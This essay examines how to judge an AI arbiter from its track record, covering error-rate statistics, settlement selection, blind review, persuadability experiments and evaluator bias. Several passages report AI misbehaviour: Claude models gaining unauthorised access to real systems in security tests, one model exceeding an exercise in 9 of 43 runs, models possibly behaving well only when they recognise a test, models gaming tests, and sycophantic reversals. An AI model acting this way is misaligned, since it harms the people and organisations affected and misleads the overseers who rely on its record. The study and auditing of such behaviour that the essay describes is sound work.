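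Leaving aside correct awards that a court overturns by mistake, the share of awards overturned is:

share that are wrong × chance that the loser challenges a wrong award × chance that the court then overturns it

If 10% of an arbiter's awards are wrong, losers challenge a fifth of those, and courts overturn a tenth of those challenged, the share of all awards that are wrong and overturned is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.2%. If only 1% are wrong but losers challenge 40% of those and courts overturn half of those challenged, the share is also 0.2%. So two arbiters could have identical records in court even though one makes ten times as many mistakes.

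Courts are also more likely to notice some errors than others. They can easily spot a statute that doesn't exist, but they will rarely notice that the evidence was weighed badly in a well-written award. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious signs such as invented cases.

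Compliance is an even weaker guide to the quality of decisions. According to Drahozal and colleagues, there is no support for arbitration specialists' frequent claim that losers voluntarily comply with 90% of international awards. Even if the figure were true, it wouldn't show that the awards were good, because a loser may pay just because resisting would cost more. If software releases the money from escrow automatically, as in some versions of Forethought's proposal, compliance will be perfect however bad the decisions are.

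Asking the parties whether they were satisfied can reveal problems, such as a filing form that left no room for their evidence. But satisfaction also depends on who won, and a party that wins because of a mistake has little reason to complain. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that if the American Arbitration Association's system is faster and cheaper and users say they are comfortable with its quality and fairness, the case for cautiously expanding it becomes straightforward. Users can judge speed and cost fairly well, but they can't easily judge quality because they never see the AI's analysis or its draft.

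In mediation, high acceptance can go with lower satisfaction. Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which language models played the parties. When every party put the other side's interests first, the share of mediations in which all parties accepted the result rose from 82% to 97%, while average satisfaction fell slightly, from 54.8 to 53.4 out of 100. These figures alone are weak evidence about real people, but real people also agree to things to keep the peace and regret them later.

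### Win rates and the disputes that settle

A provider can easily publish how often claimants win, but a lopsided figure does not by itself show bias. In the Arbitrus test, respondents won 66 of the 100 cases, including 10 of the 12 insurance disputes. Gandall and colleagues concede that this could indicate a structural bias, but think it more likely that the respondents had the better legal arguments. Nobody had established who should have won any of the cases, so the figures fit both explanations.

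Real disputes add another difficulty, because many settle before anyone decides them. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes that don't settle are not a random sample. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the model behind this claim in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

Each case has a strength, and the claimant wins if it is above some legal threshold. Neither side knows the strength exactly, so each estimates it with some error and works out the claimant's chance of winning. The parties go to a hearing only if their estimates are far enough apart:

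*P*c − *P*r > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

*P*c is the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, and *P*r is the respondent's estimate of the same chance. *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a hearing, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the amount at stake. If a hearing costs $20,000 more than a settlement and $100,000 is at stake, they will go to a hearing only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

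Suppose the respondent thinks the case is one standard deviation weaker than the claimant does. If the claimant thinks it is exactly at the threshold for winning, the claimant estimates a 50% chance of winning, while the respondent puts the claimant's chance at 16%. They are 34 points apart, so they go to a hearing. If the claimant thinks the case is two standard deviations below the threshold, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, which are close enough for them to settle. The cases that reach a decision therefore tend to be close ones, because clear cases tend to settle.

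Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of decided cases that claimants win will approach 50% as the parties' estimates become more accurate, whichever side the law favours. Most studies have not found a win rate of 50%. Klerman and Lee conclude that win rates are still informative, because the parties' estimates are usually not accurate enough to bring the rate to 50% regardless of the law. But they find wide support for the idea that decided cases differ from settled ones.

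In one study, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims and judged whether an error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. If the two groups were equally large, claims involving an error would make up half of all claims but only 30% of those at trial. Anyone who looked only at trials would think that most malpractice claims were baseless. The difference can also go the other way. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, juries found 82% of defendants guilty when the parties had fought the case, compared with 37% when the parties had tried to settle.

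Claimants' win rate before an AI arbiter could stay the same even if the arbiter changed. Suppose an upgrade makes the model stricter about proof. At first claimants win less often. Then those with weak evidence learn to settle or stop filing, and the win rate recovers, even though the model is still stricter than before. The Kleros researchers avoided this problem by giving both versions of Claude the same 99 files.

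The American Arbitration Association's system also requires both sides to agree to use it. A party that expects the AI to rule against it can refuse, and the dispute then never enters the record.

### Whose record it is

A human arbitrator signs each of the association's awards, so the published result reflects the work of both the AI and the arbitrator. Suppose one model's drafts are wrong in 10% of cases and arbitrators correct four-fifths of those errors, while another model's drafts are wrong in 2% of cases and arbitrators correct none. Either way, 2% of the signed awards would be wrong, and nothing in them would show that one model was less accurate. If the provider later dropped the human review, the error rate would rise to 10% with the first model and stay at 2% with the second.

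Arbitrus is likely to run into this problem. Gandall and colleagues write that human reviewers would have caught both of the ill-fitting authorities in their test, but they plan to have people review a client's first few arbitrations and then phase out the reviews. A client might be reassured by those early awards and then receive later ones that no person has checked.

Outsiders rarely see even the signed awards, since most arbitration is confidential. What does become public can also be misleading. Only 42.4% of the court petitions that Drahozal and colleagues collected led to an opinion on Westlaw, a legal research database. Earlier studies relied on such databases and considerably overestimated how often courts refuse to enforce awards, because routine approvals seldom produce an opinion that the databases include.

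Parties' briefs are even harder to find than awards. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a persuasive award ignored the loser's best argument.

### What a better record would hold

A provider could learn much more from Forethought's parallel trial if human arbitrators decided a random sample of its cases without seeing the AI's draft. An arbitrator who has read the draft may be drawn towards it, which would inflate the agreement rate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a study of AI agents that handle customers' requests, in which the reviewers likewise saw none of the automated verdicts. They recorded separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly and whether it had followed the company's policy. Separate marks would also be useful in arbitration, because they would show when an award reached the right result for bad reasons.

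One human decision per case isn't enough. The two reviewers in that study had the same policy document and still found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had followed it. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, used three independent blind reviewers for each of 45 solutions and compared how far an AI grader departed from the reviewers with how far they departed from each other. A provider could do the same with awards. If the AI rules for the landlord when three arbitrators all rule for the tenant, it has probably made a mistake, whereas a two-to-one split among the arbitrators means the case is close. This would be expensive, but the provider would only need to do it for a sample.

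Blind comparison can't reveal a mistake that the arbitrators share, so a record should also include planted cases with known answers. A provider could write a file in which the claim was clearly filed too late, or the invoices add up to less than the claimant says, and mix it in with the real ones. The provider can also test the human review by giving arbitrators some invented files with deliberately wrong drafts and counting how many they correct. Only easy questions have undisputed answers, so a good score on planted cases shows that the system avoids blunders but not that it has sound judgement.

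Testing pairs of files with the parties swapped would help a provider explain a result like the 66 wins for respondents. The provider could exchange the parties' names and descriptions, so that the large insurer becomes the claimant and the small manufacturer the respondent, or change only which side's brief the model reads first. If the facts and law are otherwise the same, the claimant should win both versions or lose both. The provider would have to leave the claimant's and respondent's legal positions unchanged, because claimants normally have to prove their case and respondents don't. Like other tests that change one fact, this one would not detect an arbiter that was too demanding of every claimant.

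Outsiders could also learn more from published totals of how often arbitrators changed the AI's drafts if the provider broke them down by model version, dispute type, the side each change favoured and the arbitrator's reason for it.

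## How far a good record supports trust in the next decision

Suppose a provider keeps that better record. Its AI arbiter has decided 300 disputes, independent experts have checked every decision, and all 300 were right. A company is now considering naming this arbiter in a contract. According to steps 4 and 5 of the argument, the company's dispute will resemble the past ones, so the record justifies trust in the next decision.

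### What 300 clean cases rule out

An arbiter can have a clean record and still make mistakes. One that errs in 1 case out of 1,000 would get through 300 cases without an error about 74% of the time. One that errs in 1 case out of 50 would manage it only 0.2% of the time, so 300 clean cases are good evidence against an error rate that high.

To find where the line falls, let *p* be the chance that any one decision is wrong. If the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

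(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The statistical rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, with 95% confidence, after 300 cases without an error. If the true rate were higher, a record with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

The 1% is an upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. A formula of Laplace's, which treats every error rate as equally plausible beforehand, gives a 1/302 chance, or about 0.3%, that the next decision is wrong. One error in the 300 cases would raise the upper limit only to about 1.6%.

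For a customer disputing a $60 card charge, a 1% risk of a wrong decision hardly matters. A company that could be ruined by a wrong award might want the risk below 1 in 10,000, and showing that would take 30,000 cases without a wrong decision.

### When one model decides every case

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful when one model decides them all. A model that misinterprets warranty clauses will probably get most warranty disputes wrong, so a thirtieth correct warranty decision adds little to what the first few showed.

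Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same village, who tend to give similar answers. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent interviews that would be equally informative. For *n* cases in groups of *m*, the formula is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors in cases of the same type. If *ρ* is 0, the errors are independent, and if it is 1, the arbiter gets either all cases of a type right or all of them wrong.

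If the 300 cases consist of 10 types of dispute with 30 cases each, and *ρ* is 0.9, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 11. The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, but solving the original equation gives an upper limit of about 24%. The table shows how the limit changes under other assumptions.

| Clean record | Correlation within a type | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the error rate |
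|---|---|---|---|
| 300 independent cases | 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 10 types of 30 cases | 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 10 types of 30 cases | 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 10 types of 30 cases | 0.9 | 11 | 24% |
| 10 types of 300 cases | 0.9 | 11 | 24% |
| 100 types of 3 cases | 0.9 | 107 | 3% |

With a correlation of 0.9, ten times as many cases of the same ten types barely change the limit. Spreading the original 300 cases over 100 types lowers it to 3%.

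These numbers are only illustrative. The formula was designed for averages, so it gives only a rough limit here, and the right value of *ρ* for an AI arbiter is unknown. It can't be estimated from a clean record, which has no errors to show whether errors cluster, so the provider would have to use harder tests that the model sometimes fails. A correlation of 0.9 may well be too high, since GPT-5.2's errors on Indian contract law were concentrated in remedies, yet it still got seven of those ten cases right.

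AI failures outside the law also cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other incident as severe. A rate of four in 481 million is a poor guide to what a model will do the next time someone makes the same setup error.

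#### New types of dispute

The 24% limit treats the ten types as a random sample of all the types the arbiter will meet. If every future dispute came from the same ten types, in the same proportions, the limit would return to about 1%, because the record would already cover every type the arbiter had to decide. A party with a warranty dispute could also use only the 30 clean warranty cases, which put the error rate for that type below about 10%.

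The record puts no limit on the error rate for types of dispute that are missing from it. An arbiter with a perfect record on invoices and warranties could still be wrong about every quarrel between joint-venture partners. The 24% is also an average over many types, so the arbiter may be wrong more often than that on some of them.

So the inference depends heavily on step 4, and whether a dispute is of a new type is often debatable. If one joint-venture partner sues the other over an unpaid invoice, the dispute could count as an invoice case or a partnership case. This is the difficulty Hart described in deciding which cases are alike.

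### What a fixed model offers that a person can't

A human arbitrator's errors cluster too, because someone who misunderstands warranties will misunderstand them in case after case. A typical arbitrator also has far fewer than 300 checked decisions. A roster of 50 arbitrators could build up a longer record with more independent errors, but that record would describe the roster as a whole rather than the one arbitrator who hears a party's case.

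A provider can also test a model in ways that nobody could test a person. Partridge and Eldridge needed six weeks to get 30 sentences from each of their judges. A provider could give a fixed model thousands of invented files covering hundreds of types of dispute, without waiting for real ones to arise, and run them again whenever it had a new concern. A fixed model also doesn't tire or age, so its first award and its ten-thousandth come from the same decision-maker, whereas an arbitrator may have changed their mind about many things since making an award twenty years ago.

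AI developers already run tests on this scale. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 project in which OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict a model's behaviour before release. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and the method could not predict rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. To measure its error rate that precisely, an arbitration provider would need experts to work out the right answer to each file, which is much slower than running the model.

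Retesting also covers only the situations that testers thought to include. *The perilous state of frontier AI* points out that tests use predefined settings, while real use exposes a model to an unbounded range of them. A fixed set of files also becomes less useful once models pass all of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate the company's research. The provider would have to keep writing harder files, which the experts would find harder to score.

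Still, parties who accept human arbitrators on reputation have never had a statistical limit on the error rate, though they do have long experience of people. Most lawyers have a fair idea of how a sensible construction arbitrator would handle an unfamiliar case, including when to ask for help. They have much less experience of how a model that handles invoices well behaves with something new.

### Limits that more cases don't remove

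#### Higher stakes

Forethought and Hall recommend starting with small disputes. This is sensible because small disputes are common and mistakes in them do little harm. Forethought also expects low-stakes negotiation to be a good way to learn how to design higher-stakes systems. Lessons about design probably do carry over to bigger disputes, but a system's error rate in small disputes may not hold in bigger ones.

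A $20 million construction dispute usually differs from an $8,000 one in more than the amount at stake. It may involve a dozen contracts, rival experts on why the building was late, and witnesses who contradict each other. If a provider limits its system to construction claims of up to $25,000, as the American Arbitration Association did, the system's record will include none of this. Large sums also change how people behave. Hall, writing for a16z crypto, warns that when a lot of money depends on an ambiguous event, "every resolution mechanism becomes a target for being gamed".

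A provider could gradually raise the limit on the value of disputes the AI decides, say from $25,000 to $50,000, and have human arbitrators decide a sample of the larger cases without seeing the AI's drafts. Errors would need to be counted separately in each new band. Thirty independent cases without an error would suggest an error rate below about 10% in that band, and 300 would suggest a rate below 1%. This method needs enough comparable disputes, and there may never be 30 worth $100 million each, so trust at that level will always involve some extrapolation, whether the arbitrator is a person or a model.

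#### New law and new tactics

A long record under an old law gives a party little reason to trust a decision under a new one, because the model may keep applying the old rule.

Later parties can also study the arbiter's published decisions to learn what it responds to, which the first claimants couldn't do. The same model may then do worse, because its record came from people who weren't yet trying to exploit it. Publishing more decisions makes exploitation easier, though it also helps honest parties judge the arbiter.

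#### A new version

An upgrade like the one in the Kleros experiment means starting a new record. Running the old files through the new version is a quick way to build one, but if those files and awards are public, the new model may have been trained on the answers. The provider should keep some files unpublished for testing new versions.

AI developers still rely partly on the records of earlier models when they assess new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It cites the company's experience with previous models as one argument that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's rating of this risk rose from "very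 low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports.

Some people who know current AI models well think highly of their record but don't assume later models will do as well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

### Two arbiters with the same record

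Hall gives an example from prediction markets, where traders had put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A judge could follow the official result or the consensus of credible reporting, which indicated different winners.

In most elections the official result and credible reporting agree. Suppose one AI judge always follows the official result and another always follows credible reporting. After a hundred ordinary elections both would have a perfect record, but they would disagree about Venezuela, where the official result and credible reporting conflicted. More ordinary elections wouldn't help a trader tell which judge a contract used.

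A record of fair decisions in small disputes doesn't show that an arbiter will be fair when more money is at stake. An arbiter that is always fair and one that is fair only when the sum is small would have produced the same record if all their past disputes were small.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. To update the odds between two explanations, multiply them by how much more likely the evidence is under one than under the other. Here the evidence is equally likely under both, so the odds stay where they were. The table follows a party that starts with three possibilities in mind and then sees 300 correct decisions on small, independent cases. (The starting figures are invented.)

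| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of this record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fair and correct | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Fair and correct only while stakes are low | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| Wrong in 5% of all cases | 10% | 0.00002% | almost 0% |

The record nearly rules out the possibility that the arbiter makes frequent mistakes everywhere, so the party is right to trust the arbiter more than before. But the odds between the first two possibilities are still 8 to 1, as they were at the start, and they would be the same after 300,000 small cases. The probability that the arbiter is fair only at low stakes has even risen slightly, because the record has nearly eliminated one of the alternatives.

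An arbiter could fit the second description without anyone intending it. The model might have learned a shortcut that works in small claims, such as favoring whichever side has better paperwork, but fails when both sides' paperwork is excellent. Or the company running it might leave small cases alone but adjust the instructions when a major client has a lot to lose. Human arbitrators present the same difficulty, because one who hopes for appointments to large cases has good reason to decide small ones scrupulously.

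Hall argues that a language model has no financial stake in the outcome and can't be bribed. That is a fair reason to think the second possibility unlikely from the start, but it depends on what kind of thing a model is and would be just as good if the model had no record. It also doesn't apply to the people who run the model.

#### Changing the sum in dispute

The obvious way to test whether an AI arbiter stays fair when more money is at stake is to rerun old cases with every amount multiplied by 1,000. If its decisions change for no legal reason, the provider has learned that the amount affects them, which no number of small cases could have shown. If its decisions stay the same, that is some evidence that the arbiter is always fair, but only if it treats the altered files as real.

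Evaluators of AI models already disagree about how to interpret a good record. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the newer models realised they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so the results alone can't show which is right.

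An arbitration provider can make its test files harder to recognise. A $60 card charge changed to $60,000 looks odd, so it would be better to write large disputes from scratch, with the contracts and correspondence they usually produce. Forethought, discussing confidential auditing, suggests building a system that tries to tell real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how well it does. A provider could run such a detector on its test files. If a capable detector can't tell them from real files, the arbiter is less likely to.

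### Why the record is good

Two clean records can also deserve different amounts of trust because they have different causes. For example, Anthropic argued in an August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that make them, assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

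Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A wrong award is also very different from a catastrophe.

If an AI system has done no serious harm because it was unable to, its record gives good reason to trust it today but little reason to trust a more capable successor. Similarly, an AI arbiter's clean record might be due partly to human review, or to handling only small claims with complete documents. A provider that cites the record as grounds for dropping those limits may be removing the conditions that produced it.

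A stronger successor model should misread fewer contracts, so on accuracy alone it may deserve more trust. But it may also be better at recognising tests and at writing convincing reasons for a bad decision.

### Evidence from inspection

A party needs evidence that would differ between an arbiter that is always fair and one that is fair only at low stakes. Inspectors could look for it in the model, in how the developer trained it, and in the conduct of the company that runs it.

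#### The model and its training

One approach is to test the inspectors first on models with a known bias. A developer could train several copies of the model to favour the company whenever more than $1 million is at stake, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask inspectors to pick out the biased ones. Suppose they catch nine out of ten biased copies and rarely flag an ordinary one. If they then find nothing wrong with the real arbiter, the odds that it is fair at high stakes as well as low ones rise from 8 to 1 in the earlier example to about 80 to 1. The probability that it is fair only at low stakes falls from 11% to about 1%, a reduction that 300,000 small cases couldn't achieve.

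The weakness is that accidental flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Anthropic concludes from its experience with deliberately adversarial training only that unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

Knowing what a developer rewarded in training can also help explain a good record. If the developer rewarded drafts that arbitrators approved, the model may have learned to write drafts that get approved, which is mostly but not always the same as deciding well. If the test files were in the training data, a perfect score is very weak evidence of good judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is similarly hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the tests that AI companies publish. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.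 Looking for bias in contract disputes is narrower and probably easier, but an arbitration provider that rents its model from another company may not know how that company trained it.

#### The operator

Someone inspecting the provider would want to know who can edit the arbiter's instructions, whether large clients get different instructions, and which model version decided each case. The parties can't learn this from the awards, but the provider could answer most of these questions from its own logs.

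Inspectors with good access can report qualifications that a company's own summary may leave out. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

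Outsiders still had to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted. Even people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret, because much of it had several plausible readings. An inspector of an arbitration provider would face similar restrictions, because the parties' files are confidential.

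The inspector's independence also matters. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, and its willingness to criticise Anthropic's methods counts in its favour. But a customer who distrusts an arbitration provider has little reason to trust an inspector whom the provider chose and can dismiss. It would help if a court or regulator, or consumer and business groups jointly, appointed the inspector.

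Forethought describes another way to handle confidentiality, in which two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor. The auditor would read all of one side's records, answer questions agreed in advance, and report whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The data would then be deleted from its servers. In arbitration, the auditor could check, without showing anyone a large client's files, whether a provider had given that client special instructions. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability. The parties would also need a reason to trust the auditor, which would be another AI system with its own record.

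## How the parties can influence an AI arbiter

An arbitrator has to be open to persuasion, because a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result. But if the arbitrator is too easy to persuade, the side with the better lawyer wins regardless of the merits. Two customers with the same claim could get different results because only one could afford good help, and step 2 of the argument would fail even if the model stayed the same.

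Persuadability is how much a decision depends on who argued the case when the facts and law stay the same. Human arbitrators presumably have this weakness too. A fixed AI model has a second weakness, because a party may be able to test its submission on the same model before the case begins.

### How much the advocate matters

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how persuadable language models are, using 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed. Five each came from US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. For half of these, the advocates had also read a summary of the arguments from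 the real case.

The researchers then tested about a dozen models as judges, most of them with both more and less reasoning, for a total of 20 set-ups. In each of 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so each advocate should win about half the time if the advocates don't influence the judge.

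For any two advocates, pairwise persuadability is:

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is |75 − 25| / 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won. The stronger advocate's win rate is 0.5 plus the score.

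The score can make the effect of having the stronger advocate look smaller than it is. With the judge in this example, a party in an evenly balanced case has a 75% chance of winning if it has the stronger advocate and a 25% chance if its opponent does. Swapping advocates would therefore change the party's chance by 50 percentage points, twice the score.

All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, usually GPT-4o, in 63% to over 90% of trials. With the most persuadable judge, a DeepSeek model, swapping those two advocates would have changed a party's chance of winning by about 80 percentage points.

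Luck slightly inflates these figures. Each judge saw each pair of advocates only about 100 times in each half of the experiment, and 100 coin tosses rarely split exactly 50–50, so even a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 0.04 on average. Every judge's result was statistically significant, but the lowest average score was only 0.08, and some of that is probably luck. The cases were also unusually hard, and a better advocate should have much less influence in simple cases.

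### What a low score means

A judge can get a low persuadability score because it forms its own view of a case and keeps to it, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, so that both advocates win about half the time. The first kind of judge may be very good, but it could get the same score as the second, which is useless.

Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help distinguish them. In one, each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then received the facts again with a GPT-5.1 argument for the side it had ruled against. In the other, they reversed the order in which the judge read the two sides in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The table gives the results for five of the judges, with persuadability scores converted to win rates.

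| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Winner changed when order reversed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
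| GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest persuadability of all 20 judges. But a one-sided argument changed its decision 82% of the time, and reversing the order changed the winner in 58% of trials, which is no better than tossing a coin. Someone choosing an arbiter by persuadability score alone could have picked it. One-sided arguments rarely changed the decisions of the three large models at the top of the table, so their fairly low scores probably do reflect a real leaning towards one party. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, while GPT-5-nano did so in 8.

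#### The order of the arguments

Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on which of the 20 judges was deciding. Suttle and Lillis argue that in almost all cases this is more than ordinary variation between runs, because most judges gave their usual answer about 90% of the time when they had no arguments to read.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of order for some judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of the time, and its 11% could be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for only about 6% disagreement, so order probably did affect it, unless reading arguments also makes its answers less consistent.

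According to the researchers' figures, seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position, and five of those favoured the side they read second. If a provider always shows the model the claimant's papers first, such a preference becomes a bias for or against claimants. The provider can run every case in both orders and treat a change of winner as a sign that the case is close. This may be less necessary with newer models, since Lukassen and colleagues found that the order of two answers hardly affected the 2026 models they tested.

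#### Arguing with a decision

Suttle and Lillis also ran the one-sided test as a conversation, in which the judge could see its own earlier decision and then received the opposing argument as a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% of the time in this version, up from 11%. GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often, 11% of the time instead of 17%. The researchers link Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, and note that this is much less of a problem when two parties argue opposite sides.

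In appeals to an AI, such as the automated review in Forethought's proposed service, some models may reverse the earlier decision too readily if they see it followed only by the loser's complaint. It would be safer to let the winner reply, and to have a new run of the model read both submissions without seeing the earlier result.

### Better law or better writing

An advocate who wins by raising a legal point that the judge would have missed has probably improved the decision. If the advocate wins by making the same points more smoothly, the decision is no better, and the loser has good reason to complain.

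To test how much legal content matters, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself before four judges. One version of each advocate had read the arguments from the real case and the other hadn't. The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, which suggests that legal content matters. But its win rate ranged from only 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was significant on its own. In the main experiment, giving every advocate the real arguments hardly reduced the gap between strong and weak advocates. Much of the stronger advocates' success may therefore come from how they select and present their points.

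The choice of advocate also tended to matter less in the Irish cases than in the American ones. The researchers take this as a hint that judges respond to legal content, because models probably know less Irish law and so are less able to recognise a good point about it. There were only five cases from each country, so the difference could also come from the particular cases.

Some tactics worked with one AI judge and failed with another. When two advocates made a different number of points, the one who made more points won 43% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro on its lower reasoning setting, but 59% of the time before Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning switched on. A party that knows which model will decide its case can shorten or lengthen its submission accordingly.

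#### Comparison with people

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments, choosing the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. This could mean the AI judges respond to something lawyers don't value. The evidence is weak, though, because the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and guessing would have produced about 90.

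The experiment can't show whether AI arbiters are more persuadable than human ones. Suttle and Lillis leave the comparison with senior lawyers and judges to future work. Firms pay a great deal for good advocates, which suggests they expect human arbitrators to be persuadable too. Someone could give a few dozen arbitrators the same cases and arguments, but each arbitrator could decide a case only once, because they would remember it.

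An AI arbiter as persuadable as a person might still be an improvement if both sides could get equally good help. A homeowner who would once have faced a company's lawyers alone can now ask a model to draft the claim. Claude and Gemini were similarly persuasive as advocates, and the judges' scores were typically lowest when those two faced each other.

### Which AI wrote the submission

Even if every party uses an AI model, they might not get equal help, because the choice of model can matter. The closest evidence comes from hiring, where models screen applications that other models have written. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10.

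When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters from the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average and those from the least favoured scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Letters from two small models that applicants could run on their own laptops for free scored lowest with or without the CV. In the worst combination of models, about 2 in 25 strong candidates lost out to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter.

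Some evaluators also prefer their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring and found that candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were about 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written applications. The preference was weaker and less consistent when other models wrote the competing applications. Pagan and colleagues found that, when the CV was available, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no advantage.

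Contracts and invoices should reduce such effects in arbitration, as CVs did in hiring. The risk is greater when there are few documents and the case depends on each side's account of what happened. A customer who writes their account without AI might then be at a disadvantage if the arbiter favors AI writing.

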